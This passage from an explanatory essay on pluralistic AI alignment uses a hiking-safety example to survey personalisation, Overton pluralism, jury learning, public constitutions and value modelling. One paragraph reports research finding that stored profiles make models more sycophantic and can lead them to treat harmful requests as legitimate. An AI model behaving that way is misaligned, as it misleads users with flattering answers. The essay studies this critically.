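Personalised safety models go further and define risk partly by the user's circumstances. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a filter that estimates the risk of each action an AI agent takes in several categories, such as leaking private data. Each estimate depends on the user's profile and history, and each category has a weight. An agent could therefore book the ledge walk for a climbing instructor but not for someone with vertigo. Without help, the chatbots of early 2025 did badly at this. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gave models a description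 of the user and scored their user-specific safety out of 100. GPT-4o scored 20.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.2.

Users can't fully make up for this by describing themselves. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) found in *Safe for Whom?* that even the facts professionals considered most relevant didn't close the gap for vulnerable users. Knowing more about the user can also make answers worse. According to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), a model with access to personal history may treat a harmful request as legitimate because it fits what the model knows about the person. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that profiles and stored memories made 13 models considerably more likely to agree with the user, so a chatbot that remembers how much Carla loves climbing may tell her what she hopes to hear.

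The most serious objection is that other people bear some of the consequences. When an agent learned what Ana meant by "romantic", Ana was the one who slept in the room, but Carla's reading of "safe" affects her daughter, who didn't choose it, and perhaps the volunteers who would have to rescue the girl from the mountain. Parents make such decisions all the time, so this doesn't show that the chatbot should ignore Carla. But most countries don't let parents decide whether a child needs a car seat, and a system that only learns each parent's threshold for "safe" can't include such a rule.

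### Give several answers

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could reflect disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever perspective someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

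If David asked about the ledge, an Overton-pluralistic chatbot would tell him that many local families take eight-year-olds there, that many other parents wouldn't because of the drop, and what each side considers important. A steerable one would answer as a mountain parent if he asked it to. A distributional one that represented both towns together would say "safe" to half the parents who asked and "unsafe" to the other half, so its answer would be useless to any individual parent. Sorensen and colleagues intended this kind for other uses, such as simulating how a population would answer a survey.

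Presenting a range of views seems the most natural choice for a contested question, and researchers have started to measure how well models do it. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited about 1,200 people in the United States and gave each of them three questions from a pool of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well it was represented in answers from eight models, and voted on one another's statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A viewpoint counted as covered if its holders gave the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5. The score for an answer is then

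coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found.

The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control, for example. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws, held by 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted by the number of people who hold it, the answer would score 0.66.

The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score only to 0.687. These figures may slightly understate coverage, because someone whose view gets one fair sentence out of six might not feel "mostly represented". But that would not easily explain why all eight models missed some viewpoints.

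*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models trained to give several perspectives did so better than larger models that were only prompted to. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that some models came close to covering the full range of views but gave rarer ones too little space. In *PERSPECTRA* (2026), models tended to overestimate how many distinct opinions a set of arguments contained, so an answer with five bullet points may contain only three distinct views.

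Asking the parent first can interfere with this approach. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models covered fewer perspectives once a user had revealed a belief. Once the chatbot has heard Carla's reading, it is more likely to leave out David's. A developer might get around this by having the model write out the readings before it asks anything. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) tests a related method, in which a model lists the possible interpretations of a request with an answer for each. Carla would then read something like "If you mean safe for a child who is used to heights and has an adult within reach, yes. If you mean that a slip couldn't be fatal, no."

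Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen's team counts an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", and warns that setting the range of reasonable answers badly produces false balance. If a few parents think a toddler can manage the ledge alone, presenting their view as one side of a debate could get a child killed. The approach also fails when the system has to act. An agent that books places on a guided walk can explain both towns' views, but it still has to decide whether to book a place for David's daughter.

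### Choose a jury

A system that must give one verdict can be open about whose verdict it is. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed letting a developer specify the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts how each would label a comment, and combines the predicted labels into a verdict. The predictions come from a model that uses the comment and what it has learned about each annotator. The system repeats the draw many times so that the result doesn't depend on which annotators happen to be picked in a single draw.

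Suppose a jury for the hiking route has twelve seats, and half of all mountain guides call the route safe.

| | Mountain parents | Coastal parents | Guides | Expected votes for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.8 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 6.9 |
| Jury B | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.4 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 5.1 |

Jury A will usually call the route safe and Jury B unsafe, although nobody has changed their mind. An ordinary classifier's verdicts also depend on who labelled its data, but its users can't see that dependence. When Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online discussions to design juries to decide whether comments were toxic, the moderators chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the verdicts.

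Unlike real jurors, these jurors never meet, so they can't persuade each other or hear from a guide that the cable is new. A seat for a "coastal parent" also represents that group less well than it seems to, since Li and colleagues found that people's backgrounds explained little of the variation in their harm ratings. The system fills the seat with one coastal parent's predicted opinion, and that parent could be among the one in five who call the route safe.

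Later work has tried to give more weight to the people at risk. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) had a model predict which group a hostile comment was aimed at and how members of that group would rate it. This makes good sense for insults, because the targets often know best what hurts. It is harder to apply to the ledge example, where the people at risk are eight years old. Annotation platforms don't recruit children that young, and few people would want to leave the decision to them.

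### Let the public write the rule

In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. The organisers turned statements with broad support across the groups into a constitution, and Anthropic trained one model on it and another on the constitution its own staff had written.

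The two documents shared roughly half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models trained on each document did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own constitution but in 2024 added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

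*Collective Alignment* describes a 2025 project in which OpenAI had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank several possible answers to contentious requests, then compared their rankings with what its Model Spec would favour. The rankings mostly agreed with the spec. Where they didn't, staff drafted changes to it, adopting some and rejecting others. For example, many participants would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company kept its restrictions because of the risk of mass persuasion.

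Both companies kept the final say, and 1,000 people can't speak for everyone who uses a chatbot. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found only one attempt to make this kind of constitution more participatory, and it included only US citizens. A company could fix that with a bigger and more varied sample, but people who endorsed the same sentence may have meant different things by it, and that would be harder to fix.

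As with the petition for a safe playground, Carla and David could both vote for the rule "The AI should put children's safety first". The tool would record two votes in favour, even though David wants to keep children off the ledge and Carla wants them to learn to handle heights.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for such differences in PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most popular value, requested by 49%, but some of them wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to state unpopular views. A model that always sides with the experts would please one of these groups and annoy another. In an earlier project they cite, people in several countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants understood this as a demand for good output, while Japanese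 and German participants thought it meant the AI should adapt to the individual.

These findings are suggestive but imprecise. The PRISM answers averaged 40 words, so someone who asked for sources may also have wanted expert opinion but not mentioned it. Two of the people who classified the answers independently labelled a sample by the values mentioned, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.49.

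A vote on a sentence therefore measures how many people like the sentence. OpenAI's participants ranked answers, so they were at least judging the same texts. Anthropic's method could have included a similar check by asking each popular rule's supporters to judge a few concrete requests, and keeping the rule only if their verdicts roughly agreed, though many rules would probably fail. Anthropic's participants had already split over whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty, so the public constitution doesn't settle that question, and the ledge example raises much the same one.

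### Agree on the case and leave the reasons open

People who can't agree on a principle may still agree on what to do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) called such agreements "incompletely theorized." Three people can vote for the same law protecting an endangered species, one because they believe humans have duties to nature, another because its extinction might upset an ecosystem, and a third because the species might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought that judges and legislators rely on such agreements constantly, partly because they have little time for philosophy and partly because nobody has to see their deepest beliefs rejected.

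Without having to say whether the route is safe, parents from both towns and the guides might all accept that the chatbot should tell anyone taking a child under ten along the ledge to use a short rope. The mountain parents accept it because that is how they learned, the coastal parents because it lowers the risk, and the guides because they are tired of rescues.

Conversely, people can accept a general phrase but disagree about what it covers, as with "freedom of speech" in constitutions. Suppose both towns must approve a rule about which of the region's 100 hiking routes the chatbot may recommend for children. They already agree about 90 routes but disagree about the ledge route and nine others like it.

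| Proposed rule | Mountain town | Coastal town | Routes settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than one serious injury per 10,000 children | Accepts | Rejects | 0 |
| No more than one serious injury per 50,000 children | Rejects | Accepts | 0 |
| "Suitable for children with proper care" | Accepts | Accepts | 90 |

Adopting either number would settle all 100 routes, so one of the towns will always vote it down. The vague rule passes because neither town has to concede the ledge. The chatbot can then answer questions about 90 routes immediately, and the towns can argue about the other ten one at a time.

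This works for a council or a court, which can put off the difficult cases. A chatbot will get questions about the ledge from the first day, and if it has only the vague rule, it will settle the matter itself, which is the ambiguity collapse that Gur-Arieh and colleagues worried about. The towns would need to add an instruction for the ten open routes, perhaps to describe the ledge and say that opinions differ.

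*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes building rules for a chatbot out of cases. Researchers collect real questions, ask experts which details matter, and use a language model to vary those details. People then judge the variations, and the chatbot uses their judgments as precedents. For the ledge, they might approve an eleven-year-old in dry weather and reject an eight-year-old in rain. Which precedent is closer to an eight-year-old in dry weather depends on whether age or weather matters more, and the towns never agreed on that.

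A little evidence suggests that starting from cases helps. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) had students in two university courses write their own course policies. Those who proposed, criticised and revised rules by discussing specific cases reached more agreement than those whose software didn't support this. But two towns with no contact may find it harder to agree than classmates, who share a course and a teacher and can talk to each other.

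Leaving reasons unstated also has drawbacks, as Sunstein acknowledged. An unjust practice can last a long time if nobody has to defend it. People who agreed on the rope for different reasons may also be surprised by how sharply they disagree about a helmet.

### Who counts as a community?

All five approaches require someone to decide whose reading matters. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that a claim to represent disagreement means little until it specifies whose disagreement. Only 29 of the works named both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people clearly enough to be included in the survey's main comparison.

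"Mountain parents" might mean people who live in the town, people who grew up there, or people who take their children up the mountain, and each definition could give a different majority. Researchers often define communities by country because survey data are organised that way, but Wu and Bodhwani note that languages, religions and cultures cross borders. Climbers in two countries may agree far more with each other about ledges than with their neighbours.

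A model can also look accurate overall while getting every group wrong. Suppose a chatbot predicts that 20% of mountain parents and 80% of coastal parents call the route safe, when the actual figures are 80% and 20%. Because the towns are the same size, it still correctly predicts that half of all parents call the route safe. Wu and Bodhwani use the same numbers to show that a perfect match with the whole population can hide an error of 60 percentage points in each half.

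Even when a chatbot identifies the groups correctly, some people will disagree with their group's majority. If it gives every parent their town's majority answer, it agrees with 80% of them, compared with 50% if it gives everyone the same answer. The other 20% may be worse off than before. A father in the mountain town who thinks the ledge is reckless now hears from the chatbot, as well as from his neighbours, that people like him consider it safe.

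Carla belongs to both towns, and nothing in either town's figures tells the chatbot which answer to give her. The arithmetic also breaks down. With separate groups, the share of a whole population that calls the route safe is

P(safe) = w₁ × P(safe in group 1) + w₂ × P(safe in group 2),

where each w is a group's share of the population. If a fifth of coastal parents grew up in the mountains and count as members of both groups, the shares add up to more than 1 and the formula counts those people twice. A developer can create a third group for them, and then more for people with older children or a fear of heights, but soon each group contains three survey respondents. Asking Carla directly avoids this problem, though not the others that come with asking.

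Some of the people affected don't belong to any of the groups consulted. For example, the rescue volunteers may come from a third town. Tourists who have never heard of the local rule will also read the chatbot's answer, and may take "safe" to mean what it means at home.

For these reasons, most proposals include a minimum that no user or community can remove. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite one called "personalisation within bounds", under which people can adjust a model within certain shared rules. The difficulty is deciding who sets the bounds. If the minimum forbids recommending any ledge to a child, the coastal town has imposed its reading on the mountain town. If it only requires an adult to be present, David will say it hardly protects anyone. AI companies currently set such limits mostly by themselves, within the law.

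A minimum standard about information may be easier to accept than one about risk. Both towns could agree that the chatbot must mention the drop, the cable and the injury figures, whatever it recommends. Carla loses nothing by hearing them, and David gets the information he needs to say no. This rule still wouldn't protect a child whose parent reads the warning and goes anyway.

### A richer record of what people care about

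Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that these difficulties come partly from how AI systems and institutions represent values. A list of preferences shows what people chose but not why, and it doesn't distinguish a deeply held commitment from an impulse or an addiction. Written rules can include reasons, but nothing determines what counts as a value or how one value bears on another, so people can write slogans into them as easily as considered views.

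"Thick models of value" are a proposed family of structured representations that would limit what can count as a value, roughly as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence, without deciding which values people should hold. Such a model would be designed to separate values from passing wants and outside pressure, include shared norms, and record reasons so that a system can apply a value in situations nobody foresaw. In one example, a user asks about health, and the assistant works out that they care about "vitality and joy" rather than living as long as possible.

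On the hiking question, a system that records only thresholds has "yes" for Carla and "no" for David. A thick model might record that Carla wants her daughter to learn to judge danger for herself, and that David can accept scrapes and broken arms but not an accident that can't be undone.

This idea is promising, but the paper itself describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. Edelman and colleagues criticise attempts to clean up preference data because someone has to decide, from outside, which choices were distorted, but a thick model needs such decisions too. They want it to pick out things that "most people would recognize as legitimate values", which gives the majority a say over what counts as a value. If mountain parents call the ledge walk a tradition and coastal parents call it showing off, the model has to record it as one or the other.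 Defenders could fairly answer that people would at least be able to see that decision and dispute it.

Other critics doubt that AI can be aligned with human values at all. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on the subject and finds that most never define "values", which supports the case for a more careful approach. But it also reports the philosopher Marcus Arvan's argument that alignment is impossible. He argues that people disagree persistently about morality, and that a model that has behaved well so far could be following any of endlessly many rules, most of which will go wrong later. Recording people's reasons might rule out some of those bad rules, but it won't make Carla and David weigh a fall in the same way.

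The chatbot might still help them plan a walk together. If it is told that Carla wants her daughter to practise judging danger and that David fears only harm that can't be undone, it can look for a route where the children scramble over boulders a metre high.
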